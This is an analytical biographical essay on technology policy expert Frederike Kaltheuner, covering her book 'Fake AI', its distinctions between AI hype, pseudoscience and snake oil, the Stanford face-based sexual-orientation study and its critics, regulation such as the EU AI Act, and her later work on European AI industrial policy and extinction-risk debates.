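# Frederike Kaltheuner on AI hype, snake oil and technology policy

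## Kaltheuner, "Fake AI" and its three main terms

Frederike Kaltheuner is a technology policy expert who has worked for more than a decade on privacy, human rights and the regulation of digital technology. Much of her public work concerns the gap between what artificial intelligence (AI) can do and what companies, researchers, journalists and politicians say it can do. In *Fake AI*, a collection of short essays she edited, Kaltheuner (2021) argued that this gap itself does harm, because employers, police forces and border agencies buy systems that cannot do what the sellers promise, and society risks putting its resources in the wrong places. Other people wrote 14 of the book's 17 pieces and give different answers to the questions she poses, so the ideas in it are often not hers.

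### Career

Kaltheuner worked on privacy before AI. She studied philosophy and politics at Maastricht and Internet science at Oxford, according to the AI Now Institute, a New York think tank where she has since worked. re:publica's *Frederike Kaltheuner*, a 2017 speaker profile for the Berlin digital conference, lists her as a policy officer at Privacy International, a civil liberties organisation in London. She later became a director there and led its work on corporate surveillance. According to AI Now, her team's investigations of online advertising prompted regulators to open inquiries and some of the world's most downloaded apps to change their practices.

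In 2018, Kaltheuner, a privacy campaigner, asked Quantcast, an AI company that tracks people across millions of websites and apps, for all the data it had on her. She received pages of her browsing history, including the restaurants she had booked and the words she had translated into German, along with guesses at her gender, age and income. Some inferences were eerily accurate and others looked random ("bagel shop frequenter"). In her essay "Who am I as data?", she writes that she had expected to feel somewhat violated, but not so misunderstood. The episode helps to explain how she came to edit *Fake AI*, a book about false claims. Collecting the data is a privacy problem, but claiming to know from it who somebody is raises a further problem, which recurs throughout the book.

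Kaltheuner was a technology policy fellow at the Mozilla Foundation in 2019–2020, and the fellowship programme paid for the book. According to re:publica's *#rp22 Speaker Frederike Kaltheuner*, she became manager of the European AI Fund in June 2020. The fund makes grants to civil society organisations to help them take part in debates on AI policy. The European AI Fund (2020) announced its public launch that September, with an open call worth €1 million and Kaltheuner as interim manager. She formally became director in February 2021, according to the European AI Fund's *Annual report 2020-2021*. Mozilla was also one of the seven foundations behind the fund. The book's funding is relevant because the book is about claims made by people with a stake in them, but it doesn't count against her argument.

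She also served as a special adviser to a vice-president of the European Commission before her next full-time job. Special advisers work around 25 days a year on average, according to the European Commission (2026). In January 2022 she began to set up and run a new technology department at Human Rights Watch. By February 2025 she was senior lead for the EU and global governance at the AI Now Institute, according to the *Financial Times*. The re:publica conference's most recent profile, *Frederike Kaltheuner* (2026), describes her as the founder of a consultancy, new possible, and a senior adviser to AI Now on competition and AI industrial policy, meaning public spending, procurement and rules that aim to build up a country's or region's AI economy.

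### A book from a lull

Meatspace Press published *Fake AI* in 2021 as a 206-page paperback and a PDF. Its 23 contributors include computer scientists, journalists, policy researchers, an anthropologist and two artists. Adam Harvey asks how many pixels a face recognition system needs before it has a face to work on. Favour Borokini and Ridwan Oloyede write about financial technology in Nigeria, and Crofton Black writes about medieval legends of talking bronze heads that gave bad predictions. Several contributors draw on their own work: Deborah Raji on a machine-learning team, Andrew Strait as a content moderator for Google, and James Vincent as a technology reporter. Their accounts are better evidence of how inflated claims arise than of how common they are.

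Kaltheuner put the book together when she thought the excitement about AI was passing. Her introduction calls 2020–21 a time of "great AI disillusionment" and points to *The Economist*, which had devoted its summer 2020 technology supplement to the limits of AI. She adds that AI played a "remarkably minor role" in the response to Covid-19, although people had promoted it as an answer to cancer, poverty, crime and even death. She concludes that the world was on the downward slope of a hype cycle and that it was time to take stock.

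An interview in the book gives reason to doubt how much the pandemic proved. In January 2021 Kaltheuner spoke to Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist whose 2019 talk on "AI snake oil" had spread widely. She suggested that the shortage of grand AI promises about Covid-19 might mean the debate had matured. Narayanan replied that companies might have seen too little money in it. His caution has held up better than her optimism. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended the lull, nine months after Kaltheuner and several contributors discussed the book at an Oxford Internet Institute event, *Fake AI, pseudoscience, snake oil and hype* (2022).

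ChatGPT also changed what people were excited about. It is generative AI, meaning a system that produces text, images, code or other content. *Fake AI* briefly discusses such systems (the artist Alexander Reben trained one to write fortune cookies), but most of the systems it criticizes either classify people or are predictive AI. Predictive AI forecasts what will happen to a person, such as arrest or success in a job, to guide decisions about them. Criticisms of these systems do not carry over to generative AI without further argument.

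### Two meanings of "AI"

Kaltheuner sees the term "AI" itself as part of the trouble. Computer scientists use it as an umbrella term for a set of related techniques. Most of what is now called AI is machine learning, which finds statistical patterns in data and uses them to make predictions or produce outputs. To the public, the term is no longer tied to any technique. It can even mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most intellectual tasks about as well as people. AGI has no agreed definition, and Kaltheuner denied in 2021 that the field was heading there.

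The loose meaning of "AI" is commercially useful because a success in one part of the field, such as recognising objects in photographs, makes unrelated products sold as AI seem more credible. Narayanan adds that companies now sell as AI what people would have called regression or statistics twenty years ago. In his view, buyers dazzled by the new label skip the rigorous questions that statisticians ask about whether a method works.

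Kaltheuner's umbrella term, fake AI, covers research and products that claim to do what they either cannot or should not do. Evidence can settle whether a system works, but whether anyone ought to build it is an ethical question. "Fake" is an odd name for a system that works but should not be built. Under this term she distinguishes hype, pseudoscience and snake oil, which critics often conflate.

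### Hype

Hype means exaggerated expectations about a technology, which companies, researchers, media and politicians all help to spread. Vincent gives an example in his contribution to the book. In January 2017 he received a press release announcing the world's first toothbrush with artificial intelligence. Its sensors recorded when and for how long its owner brushed, and roughly which parts of the mouth, and an app then advised more brushing or less, though a stopwatch could have done much of this. Vincent found that the makers had announced a nearly identical brush in 2014, when the fashionable word was "smart". The brush was hardly a con, since it did track brushing, but the label exaggerated what it was.

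Gemma Milne, a science and technology writer, gives the fullest account of what hype is for. She treats it as a tool for capturing attention. It is publicity that inflates expectations and stirs excitement or fear, so that people listen less critically. She compares it to a magic show, which is harmless as long as everybody remembers that it is entertainment. Outside its original setting, an inflated message can fool people nobody meant to deceive.

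She argues that hype helps start-ups seeking investors, charities seeking grants, researchers seeking better-funded laboratories and universities seeking higher places in the league tables. It helps them whatever the substance behind it, because attention brings money, staff and standing. It also helps sound ideas through the expensive process of getting from laboratory to market. For these reasons she expects hype to stay, and counts science writers like herself among those complicit in it. Her objection is that it helps bad products equally well, which makes snake oil "an inevitable by-product".

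"Inevitable" may be too strong, or at least incomplete. If hype encourages snake oil, less hype should mean less snake oil. Yet Kaltheuner's introduction describes fake AI as rampant while reporting that hype is receding, a combination she calls curious. A time lag could explain it, since institutions go on using what they bought during the boom. Narayanan looks to the buyers instead. Hiring, he says, is already so arbitrary that an elaborate random-number generator might count as an improvement, and employers with a thousand applications for two jobs badly want a ranking. That kind of demand can continue without intense press coverage.

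### Pseudoscience

Pseudoscience consists of scientific claims that rest on fundamentally unsound assumptions. Narayanan's standard example is a paper that purports to predict criminality from pictures of faces. Even if its statistics are competent, such a paper wrongly assumes that a face contains any information about criminality.

Abeba Birhane, then a doctoral student in cognitive science in Dublin, calls this fault "Cheap AI", which results when people wrongly see AI as a solution to problems it cannot solve. She traces it to the belief that trustworthiness, emotion or sexual preference are fixed traits with outward signs that a machine can detect in a face or a walk. She places it in a tradition of race science that goes back to 1795, when Johann Friedrich Blumenbach divided humanity into five varieties. Researchers have repeatedly looked for meaningful biological differences between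 races, she writes, and have found more average variation within the groups than between them. The old idea still returns in new vocabulary. Kaltheuner concludes from the essay that AI has given new legitimacy and an air of progress to discredited ideas that predate it.

"Cheap" refers to who bears the harm if a system fails. Its proponents risk at most their reputations, while the people they test it on may face discrimination or worse. Presenting a prejudice as a hypothesis hides this difference, because a hypothesis seems to deserve a test before anyone rejects it, and critics and proponents then appear to be equal sides in an open debate. Birhane therefore refuses to wait and see how accurate a tool turns out to be, even though waiting seems open-minded.

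A scientist might object that fields go wrong when they rule out hypotheses in advance. Birhane's case is strong where the hypothesis is old and has failed many times, as with race science, and where "testing" it means using the tool on people who never agreed to it. Her case is weaker for facial recognition in public places, most of which she counts as Cheap AI, because matching a face to a photograph of the same person involves no theory of character. When police detain the wrong man after a bad match, the harm to him can be just as serious, but the technology has made an error at a task that, unlike phrenology, is possible in principle.

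### Snake oil

According to *Fake AI*, snake oil was originally an effective medicine. In the mid-19th century, Chinese railway workers in the United States introduced their American colleagues to a treatment for arthritis and bursitis made from the oil of a Chinese water snake. The oil was rich in omega-3 acids. Its popularity attracted profiteers, who sold inferior rattlesnake oil, or any ingredients at all, as snake oil. By the early 20th century, the phrase meant a fake cure. The parallel with AI is closer than most people who use the phrase probably realise, because a real success created the market for imitations in AI too.

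Narayanan uses "AI snake oil" to mean AI products that companies sell as solutions to problems they do not and cannot solve. His main example is software that scores job applicants on a video interview, supposedly working out from the way they talk whether they suit the job. Kaltheuner's introduction puts more weight on deceit and describes vendors who use deceptive marketing, fraud and even scams. A founder who sincerely believes in a useless hiring tool is selling snake oil by Narayanan's definition, but it is less clear that Kaltheuner's description covers him.

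### Why the distinction matters

The same idea can take all of these forms in turn. Suppose a research group publishes a paper on detecting criminals by their faces, a newspaper reports that AI can now spot them, and a company offers the technology to police forces. Each has done something wrong, but a measure that stopped one would have little effect on the others.

The company's customers can ask for proof that its product works. For a hiring tool, that would mean showing that the candidates it picks do better than those it rejects, which Narayanan says is much harder than showing a reduction in measurable bias. He suspects that governments buy so much snake oil because their procurement departments lack the expertise to judge what a tool can do. Better-trained buyers would help, and so would consumer protection law where the marketing is false.

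Asking the research group for a better accuracy score would be a mistake. Narayanan points out that he can give a classifier almost any accuracy he likes by testing it on easier or harder cases, and a high score would only make an unsound premise look respectable. Birhane wants enforceable academic standards, strict legal regulation, and colleagues who openly denounce such work. Kaltheuner saw what happens without these after two Stanford researchers published a 2017 study on predicting homosexuality from faces. Her conversations about it with policymakers and journalists often ended in the thought that perhaps AI could not do this yet, but might in the future. "Not yet" is a fair reply to an excited headline, but as a reply to pseudoscience it accepts the premise that such prediction is possible.

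Narayanan asks journalists to stop crediting discoveries to "AI" when researchers made them with AI tools, and to keep bare accuracy figures out of headlines. Careful wording has its limits. When Vincent wrote about a toothbrush, he put "embedded AI" in quotation marks and said the brush "claims" to have it, but he was unsure that this had neutralised anything. Milne would also address the pressure to publish and the competition for funding that reward exaggeration, and would keep hype out of serious deliberation on how to regulate technology.

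Some failures fit none of the three terms. Narayanan sets aside a class of "misguided research", such as election forecasting, where the scholars are rigorous but nobody has asked whom the forecasts help. Raji's essay is about bad engineering, in which teams skip tests, ignore corrupt data and release a model after a live pilot has failed because the client wants it. Such a system may attempt something feasible and be advertised modestly. She found that her own team lacked safeguards similar to those required of car makers, including data reviews, duties to report faults and a recall procedure.

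## How false claims about AI products lead to harm

In "This book is an intervention", her introduction to *Fake AI*, Kaltheuner briefly argues that real progress on narrow tasks, such as recognising objects, makes unrelated products seem credible. Employers, police forces and border agencies then buy these products. Some applicants miss out on jobs and some travellers cannot cross a border, and they often have to prove that they are who they say they are. Society also risks putting its resources in the wrong places.

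Kaltheuner argues for the first of these steps and mostly asserts the rest. She relies on Narayanan for the claim that success with objects does not carry over to predicting social outcomes. He says that such outcomes depend on a huge number of factors that researchers still struggle to quantify. She gives no example or reference for her sentences about jobs, borders, resources and the burden of proof. She also warns, drawing on the essay by Aidan Peppin, who studies technology and society, that public anger at bad AI could hold back good AI. Peppin feared another "AI winter" like those of the 1970s and 1980s, when innovation slowed and political will failed, but none has come.

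Other contributors supply some of the missing evidence. Raji describes MiDAS, an algorithm that wrongly accused more than 20,000 people in Michigan of unemployment fraud. The state used it for at least three years despite a 93% error rate, and no one seriously questioned it until after several lawsuits. In another case, a false report from an automated tenant-screening tool kept Davone Jackson out of the low-income housing that he and his family needed to escape homelessness. People lost money and homes, and had to fight to clear their names. But Raji blames corrupt data, poor testing and careless design. She does not show that officials bought MiDAS because AI had done well at something else, and bad software can do this kind of damage whether or not it is called AI.

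Showing that a false claim caused the harm requires a buyer who believed the claim and would otherwise have said no. Narayanan gives a reason to doubt that this is the usual case. He says employers who buy hiring tools without proof that they pick better candidates are either "okay with that or don't want to know". If he is right, the AI label often gives buyers an excuse more than a false belief. Rejected applicants are no better off in that case, but correcting the claim would change less than Kaltheuner's account suggests.

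The book's best example of misplaced resources comes from Nigeria. Borokini and Oloyede argue that the government fell for the idea that AI could fix structural problems on its own, and handed public duties such as identity registration to private firms instead of developing a proper policy for people without bank accounts. They worry that lenders' software will rank people without smartphones as undesirable, which would exclude the people it is supposed to include. However, they do not estimate what this costs the public, and in one of their examples government agencies receive money instead, because a company pays them an undisclosed sum for access to millions of Nigerians' identity data.

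### Who has the authority to say who somebody is?

The burden of proof is heaviest when a system contradicts people about themselves. "Who am I as data?", Kaltheuner's second essay, discusses this problem, beginning with the file that Quantcast kept on her. She distinguishes two ways companies use AI to assign identities. Advertisers take what she calls the pragmatic approach. It matters to Quantcast only whether she clicks and shops like other people labelled as women, not whether she really is a woman. In the essentialist approach, the label is meant to be true. A camera that supposedly detects Uyghurs is meant to find actual Uyghurs in a crowd. Immigration authorities that use voice recognition to infer nationality assume that an accent can settle what is mainly a legal question.

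An ethnicity score that is good enough for choosing an advertisement could end up being used by an immigration officer, for whom it matters a great deal whether the score is true. Nobody has to lie for this to happen, and better advertising standards would not prevent it. The introduction leaves out this route to harm.

Kaltheuner says it is impossible to detect gender, ethnicity or sexual orientation with AI, and that more data would not help. She argues on philosophical grounds that identity is not a property like the colour of an object, because people work it out continually between how they see themselves and how others see them. The categories also change over time, and the designers of a system choose which ones to use. She points out that if there were such a thing as a criminal face, it would have to change whenever the law did. In her interview with Narayanan, she called predicting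 identity futile because the question is who has the ultimate authority to define who we are, which has little to do with accuracy or biology. If that authority belongs to the person, a prediction that contradicts her own account of herself cannot be correct, however well the system scores on tests.

"Impossible" covers two claims here, and the philosophical one is much easier to defend than the statistical one. A system can have no authority over someone's sexual orientation and still guess better than chance what she would say about it. Kaltheuner partly concedes this when she compares such systems to people who stereotype strangers. Her argument is also weaker for facts that individuals don't decide for themselves. A traveller doesn't decide her own nationality, for example, and the objection to the accent software is simply that it uses bad evidence.

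Kaltheuner wanted regulators to set "clear red lines" around what AI cannot and should not do, as well as standards for how to use it. She welcomed Google's decision in 2020 to drop gender recognition from its image-analysis service but thought the wider industry had to go further. Her public appearances in 2022 added little to this. She made no proposals in her interview with re:publica. The re:publica programme summarised her point as being that not everything labelled AI contains AI, and the Oxford Internet Institute criticised developers' "lazy and harmful assumptions" when announcing its event, but neither text mentions a law.

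### The Stanford study of faces and sexual orientation

Kaltheuner discusses a 2017 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University in both the interview and the essay. They collected 35,326 photographs from public profiles on an American dating site, all of white people who had described themselves as gay or straight. They used an existing neural network, trained to recognise the same person in different pictures, to turn each face into a list of numbers. They then trained a model to find the patterns in those numbers that went with the labels "gay" and "straight".

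They tested the model on pairs of one gay and one straight person. It correctly identified the gay man 81% of the time from one photograph of each man, and 91% of the time from five. For women, the figures were 71% and 83%. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Human judges who saw the same kind of pictures were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

The press coverage shows how one use of AI can gain credibility from another, as Kaltheuner describes. MIT Technology Review's *facial recognition is getting incredibly powerful and ever more controversial* (2017) opened with people in China using face recognition to authorise payments and catch trains, then immediately presented the Stanford preprint as one of several "technologically impressive advances". Matching a face to an account is a different problem from inferring a person's sexual orientation from their face, even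 if the same kind of network can be used for both.

A score of 91% also sounds better than it is. *Author Note*, a defence that Kosinski and Wang last updated in 2022, works through an example with 1,000 men, of whom 70 are gay. If the model picks the 100 men it rates most likely to be gay, 47 of them are gay and 53 are straight, and it misses the other 23 gay men. Among its top ten, nine are gay. Critics objected that calling everybody straight would be right about 93% of the time, which beats 91%. Kosinski and Wang concede the arithmetic but reply that this is the wrong test, because the point is to find a small group within a large one. They are right, and the two percentages measure different things. Still, if a police force arrested the top 100, more than half of them would be straight, and in a country that punishes homosexuality, the 47 gay men would be in danger because the model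 had identified them correctly.

The main scientific dispute is over what the model had detected. Wang and Kosinski thought that much of it was face shape. Gay men in their sample tended to have narrower jaws and longer noses, and lesbians larger jaws, which they linked to the theory that hormones in the womb influence sexual orientation. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell pointed instead to differences in how people present themselves. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about things like beards, glasses and make-up. Given a lesbian and a straight woman, a rule that considered only whether each wore eyeshadow, and guessed at random when that did not separate them, was right 63% of the time. Adding six questions about things like hair length, lipstick and working outdoors raised this to 70%, about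 as accurate as the neural network with one photograph. They suggested that camera angle explained the differences in jaws and noses, since straight men tend to take selfies from slightly below, which makes the chin look larger.

Kosinski and Wang answer that the outline of the face alone was enough for over 70% accuracy for men and over 60% for women, and that the model did about as well on Facebook pictures as on dating photographs. The Facebook test is weak evidence, because people choose those pictures too. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which human judges identified gay men from Facebook pictures with about 58% accuracy, but only 52% when friends had posted the pictures.

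Leuner (2019), a master's student at the University of Pretoria, repeated the study with 20,910 new dating photographs that were not limited to a particular country or ethnic group. *A Replication Study* again found that models could predict sexual orientation better than chance, but the scores for men were lower than in the original study and, unlike in that study, lower than the scores for women.

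| Test | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski, one photograph | 81% | 71% |
| Wang and Kosinski, five photographs | 91% | 83% |
| Human judges in the same study | 61% | 54% |
| Leuner, neural network | 68% | 77% |
| Leuner, facial shape only | 62% | 72% |
| Leuner, heavily blurred photographs | 63% | 72% |

Leuner found that the angle of the head had no correlation with sexual orientation and that the models still worked after allowing for glasses and facial hair, so several of the critics' specific explanations look too simple. But photographs so blurred that little remained except the main colours of the face and its immediate background predicted orientation as well as measurements of facial shape did. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models rely mostly on bone structure. Leuner leaves open how much of their accuracy comes from the face and how much from grooming,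 presentation and lifestyle.

Kaltheuner's claim is wrong if "impossible" means that no model can beat chance. The case for calling the study pseudoscience rests on how the researchers interpreted the result, and their accounts conflict. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* quotes the original paper's statement that the findings "advance our understanding of the origins of sexual orientation". In their later defence, Kosinski and Wang write that the study "is not about sexual orientation or its origins". They also write that modern science backs the main claim of physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from faces. That statement supports Kaltheuner's worry about discredited ideas returning through AI.

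The authors' best defence concerns privacy. They say they built no tool, used only standard methods, and published to warn gay people about what companies and governments could already do. They add that the model can expose someone even if it relies only on grooming. That is true, so calling the work "pseudoscience" does not settle the matter. Kaltheuner's objection covers this case, because she opposes inferring such things without consent whether or not the inference is accurate. She calls these systems "deeply Orwellian" when they get it right and "Kafkaesque" when they do not.

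Narayanan rejects the comparison with computer security that the warning relies on. A programmer who learns of a flaw can usually fix it easily, but a gay man who learns that his photographs may reveal his sexuality can do little except leave the internet. A repressive government, meanwhile, gains a peer-reviewed paper to cite. This fear is plausible, but neither Narayanan nor Kaltheuner names a government that used the study, so the example shows how a claim gains credibility better than it shows how the claim leads to harm.

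A larger and better study could fix the problems with the selfies, the all-white sample or the error rate, so criticizing these invites the reply Kaltheuner kept hearing from policymakers, that the technology might work later. Narayanan would first ask what the prediction is for. He mentions taxi cameras that guess a passenger's gender to choose an advertisement, and sees no good reason to build them at any level of accuracy.

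### Are regulators misled?

Kaltheuner's conversations are anecdotes, but *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) made a similar complaint more systematically. It argued that debates about AI policy tended to assume the products worked, and moved on too quickly to whether they were fair or trustworthy. It sorted the failures into impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, breakdowns after release, and false or exaggerated claims about what a system could do. It thus treated false claims as only one of several sources of harm, a view closer to Raji's essay in *Fake AI* than to Kaltheuner's introduction.

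Jansen and Cath give an example from local government. In September 2020 Amsterdam and Helsinki launched public registers of the algorithms they used, and within about two weeks the philosopher Luciano Floridi praised them as an answer to problems of accountability and trust. Each register had five entries. Listing a system was voluntary, and most entries covered things like libraries and parking. The registers left out known uses in welfare and law enforcement. Amsterdam, for instance, listed a crowd-monitoring experiment but not the police trials of facial recognition in the same places.

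Jansen and Cath argue that such registers feed the hype, because they let cities respond to criticism with more information without asking whether they should use the system at all. The five entries might only reflect a slow start. A city may also understand the most sensitive systems it leaves off a list, so the registers are better evidence of weak oversight than of officials having been misled.

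In a more recent case, the burden of proving an AI system wrong fell on the person it had flagged. In October 2025 an AI gun-detection system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's crisp packet as a possible weapon. Staff had reportedly cancelled the alert before the police arrived, but officers still handcuffed and searched the teenager before establishing that there was no gun. Spotting a gun on camera is a feasible task, unlike reading character from a face. Omnilert, which makes the system, said that the process had worked as intended.

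A case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shows most clearly how a false claim can lead to a purchase and then to an injury. In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv Technologies of making false claims about how well the AI scanners it sold to schools detected weapons and ignored harmless items. According to the commission, one scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. The settlement allowed some of the schools, which may have believed the claims, to cancel their contracts. In April 2025 the FTC also acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, though it was 53% accurate in tests on general writing.

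Enforcement of this kind continued after the change of administration in 2025, though the FTC retreated somewhat. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, a writing assistant, but that case was about the tool's ability to produce fake reviews, not false claims about what it could do. The larger weakness is that the FTC can act only against deceptive or unfair business practices, and usually does so after customers have paid. It would be harder for the FTC to act against a product that should never have been built but was advertised modestly.

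The European Union went further and came closer to what Kaltheuner had asked for. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, and systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The legislators cited serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, so it is hard to call them misled on that point. The Act also bans using biometric data to infer an individual's sexual orientation, race or political opinions. This ban applies however accurate the system is, so a company cannot defend a product by arguing that it might work later.

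These bans had applied for 22 months by December 2026, but they leave large gaps. Police may still use software to support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime. The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools, so a border agency may still use such a system under the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI. In 2021, Kaltheuner gave borders as one of her two examples of harm.

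## AGI, the AI race and warnings of extinction

Kaltheuner ends her introduction to *Fake AI* by rejecting two popular beliefs about the future of AI. "We are not heading towards Artificial General Intelligence", she writes, and countries are not locked in a race that only those with the least regulation and the most investment can win. A government that holds both beliefs has strong reasons to spend quickly and regulate little.

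She doesn't argue for either denial there. Her reason for doubting AGI appears in the interview with Narayanan, who likened pursuing it to building ever taller ladders to reach the moon. Kaltheuner replied that AGI would take "an entirely different ladder altogether". She said companies were using real progress to support claims that would require a different kind of progress, and she made the same complaint about hiring software.

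The title *Fake AI* can obscure her alternative to these beliefs. She describes AI as "a powerful technology" that only a handful of companies produce, with staff who do not resemble the people most exposed to its risks and harms. In her later work on Europe, she drops the point about staff and focuses mainly on the small number of companies.

### From false products to market power

In *Reorienting European AI and Innovation Policy*, Kaltheuner, Saari and colleagues (2024) asked who would benefit from public money for AI. Their essay opens the AI Now Institute's collection *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy*, published a month after Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, called for an extra €800 billion a year of public and private investment in the EU. Kaltheuner and colleagues warned that without a clear idea of the public interest, governments would probably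 spend incoherently or enrich the firms that already dominated the market. They cited the European Chips Act, which, as other contributors had shown, subsidised manufacturers without social or environmental conditions.

They also objected to describing AI as a race between countries. They wrote that countries "do not compete like players on a field" and that it is rarely obvious what the game is. Europe had worried about falling behind Japan and the United States as early as the 1970s, and the economist Paul Krugman had called competitiveness "a dangerous obsession" in the 1990s. They thought the supposed choice between regulation and innovation was false too, because every market has some rules, and weak enforcement of privacy and competition law had helped the dominant firms grow.

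Parts of the essay apply the argument of *Fake AI* to governments as customers. The EU wanted more AI in public services because it assumed they would improve, but evidence was often lacking, and automated welfare systems had already shifted the burden of proof onto marginalised people. Industry leaders promised exponential productivity growth, but more careful studies found smaller gains. The concern about concentrated power, however, would remain even if every product worked as advertised.

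The AI Now Institute had gone further in an unsigned announcement of the project, asking whether Europe should invest in large-scale AI at all while so many of its benefits remained speculative. The institute later started a newsletter on the subject. In the launch post, Kaltheuner wrote that it would follow Europe's AI market and the Commission's initiatives.

By 2026 Kaltheuner was writing mostly about products that do work. *What Europe's AI Market Actually Looks Like* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) introduced her series with Leevi Saari, a doctoral researcher in Amsterdam and a fellow at AI Now. They set out to test the assumption that having more AI companies makes Europe better off.

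The first case in *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) is Lovable, a Swedish start-up worth $6.6 billion that lets people build websites and apps by chatting with an AI. The paper explains that Lovable passes its users' requests to models made by Anthropic and Google. It therefore pays American suppliers whenever somebody uses it, and they can change their prices or compete with it. In April 2026, images posted online appeared to show that Anthropic had built its own app maker. The European Commission counts more than 4,100 AI start-ups in the EU, together worth €161 billion, but that valuation doesn't show how much of their income leaves Europe.

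DeepL, a German translation company that trains its own models, had made a selling point of processing customers' data on its own servers. In April 2026 it announced that it would also use Amazon's cloud, which many people took as a betrayal. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) argued in *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud* that the company had little choice, since no European provider could offer DeepL's multinational customers the same fast service everywhere.

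They described a trap for European cloud companies. The most capable models are proprietary, and their makers distribute them through Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A European provider can offer only open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. The largest of these need expensive specialised chips, which would sit idle until customers came. But customers have little reason to come while the provider offers only old or small models. If the EU simply encourages businesses to use more AI, much of the new demand will go to the three American firms.

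This argument no longer depends on AI being fake. The better Anthropic's models are, the harder it is for Lovable to stop using them, so better products could make the problem worse. Kaltheuner and Saari explain the mechanism well, but their evidence comes from a few prominent companies, and they say only that payments to suppliers take "a substantial share" of revenue.

Others think Europe should worry more about using too little AI. Bruegel's *Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) argues that Europe can gain most from sound regulation and from adopting the best AI available worldwide. The Centre for European Reform (2026) adds that economists often blame Europe's low growth largely on businesses that are slow to take up new technology. Kaltheuner and Saari don't object to start-ups building on American models, but they don't estimate what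 slower adoption would cost.

### A bet on the frontier

The idea of an AI race returned in June 2026 with *Europe 2031*, a scenario by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues in which Europe mishandles AI and ends up economically and politically sidelined. Real events soon helped to spread it. On 12 June, days after the scenario's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The scenario had placed such a cut-off in 2029. Anthropic could not tell Americans from everybody else, so it blocked public access worldwide. *An export-control order in June exposed the real problem* (2026) reports that the government withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had negotiated new safeguards.

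Kaltheuner (2026), in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, shared the scenario's urgency but rejected its remedy. The scenario proposes that Europe host 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2031, partly by attracting American cloud companies, and bargain for guaranteed access to the most capable models. She calculated that this would take Europe from about 2 gigawatts of capacity to 55, which would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany consumed in 2024. The electricity figure is an upper limit because it is based on data centres running at full power all year, but even half that amount would be enormous.

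Her larger objection is that the plan makes sense only if several uncertain things are all true. AI must spread through the economy within years, although earlier technologies took decades. The leading models must stay well ahead of the rest, and their lead must be worth more to European users than the owners charge for it. Kaltheuner points out that the gap between the frontier and other models had shrunk from as much as one or two years in 2023–24 to three or four months on average, by the research group Epoch AI's measure. The scenario therefore depends on the trend reversing, for instance because AI starts to improve itself. She also notes that the United States rations Europe's access to computing power in the scenario anyway, which makes it hard to see what a guarantee would be worth.

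Maximilian Negele, one of the scenario's co-authors, debated Kaltheuner in a July podcast, *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* (Jahangir, 2026). He agreed that the scenario rested on assumptions, but argued that computing capacity would matter even if models became cheap and interchangeable, and that data centres on European soil would give Europe leverage because it could physically shut them down. Kaltheuner's analysis partly supports him, since she expects much of the profit to go to whoever owns the computing infrastructure if models become interchangeable. They disagree about whether having that infrastructure in Europe is worth much if Amazon, Microsoft and Google own it. The June order suggests that she is right to distrust American guarantees, though it also shows why access to the best models matters to governments.

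Kaltheuner no longer dismisses the strong forecasts outright. "All of this could be true", she told Negele of the scenario's assumptions, but she added that it could also be false. She put herself "more in the camp of AI as a normal technology", a phrase associated with Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly and unevenly. She now objects to governments treating one forecast as settled and using it to loosen labour protections or bypass democratic procedures, which she calls a "permanent state of exception". This argument is better than the flat denial of 2021 because it holds even for someone who thinks the forecast is quite likely to be right.

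### Warnings of extinction

Kaltheuner has said little about whether AI could wipe out humanity. Her clearest remarks date from June 2023, when she worked at Human Rights Watch. More than 350 AI executives and academics had just urged policymakers to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Ryan-Mosley (2023), in *It's time to talk about the real AI risks*, quoted her response: "Whose extinction? Extinction of the entire human race?" She said historically marginalised people were already suffering harm, and added, "That's why I find it a bit cynical." She was more worried about "absolutely reckless" uses of chatbots, such as mental health therapy.

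Kaltheuner is arguing here about priorities and doesn't claim that extinction is impossible. Asking "Whose extinction?" doesn't answer the warning either, because human extinction would also kill the people she wants to protect. Her complaint makes more sense as a criticism of executives who warn of a distant disaster while selling systems that harm people now.

Critics often use the term "doom narrative" for the claim that advanced AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity. People who hold this view call it existential risk. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) set it beside a utopian narrative in which advanced AI delivers fusion power and solves every environmental problem. In the doom narrative, the danger is so great that it dwarfs all other problems, and governments must act before it appears. Kaltheuner's denial of AGI would undercut both narratives,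 since each depends on machines far more capable than those she expected. This is an inference, as she did not apply the denial to them in 2021. Her denial would also leave some of the risk in place, because people might use less capable systems to make biological weapons.

Others make the stronger claim that such warnings serve the industry. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who says Google fired her for raising concerns about large language models, told the same 2023 conference that talk of existential risk was "a diversion tactic" and came from people who had invested billions in AI companies. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, told Context that doomsday predictions overshadowed existing harms, and that the industry risked having too much influence over regulation. AlgorithmWatch examined funding and gave the example of OpenAI, which has offered grants since 2023 for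 research on the safety of superhuman systems.

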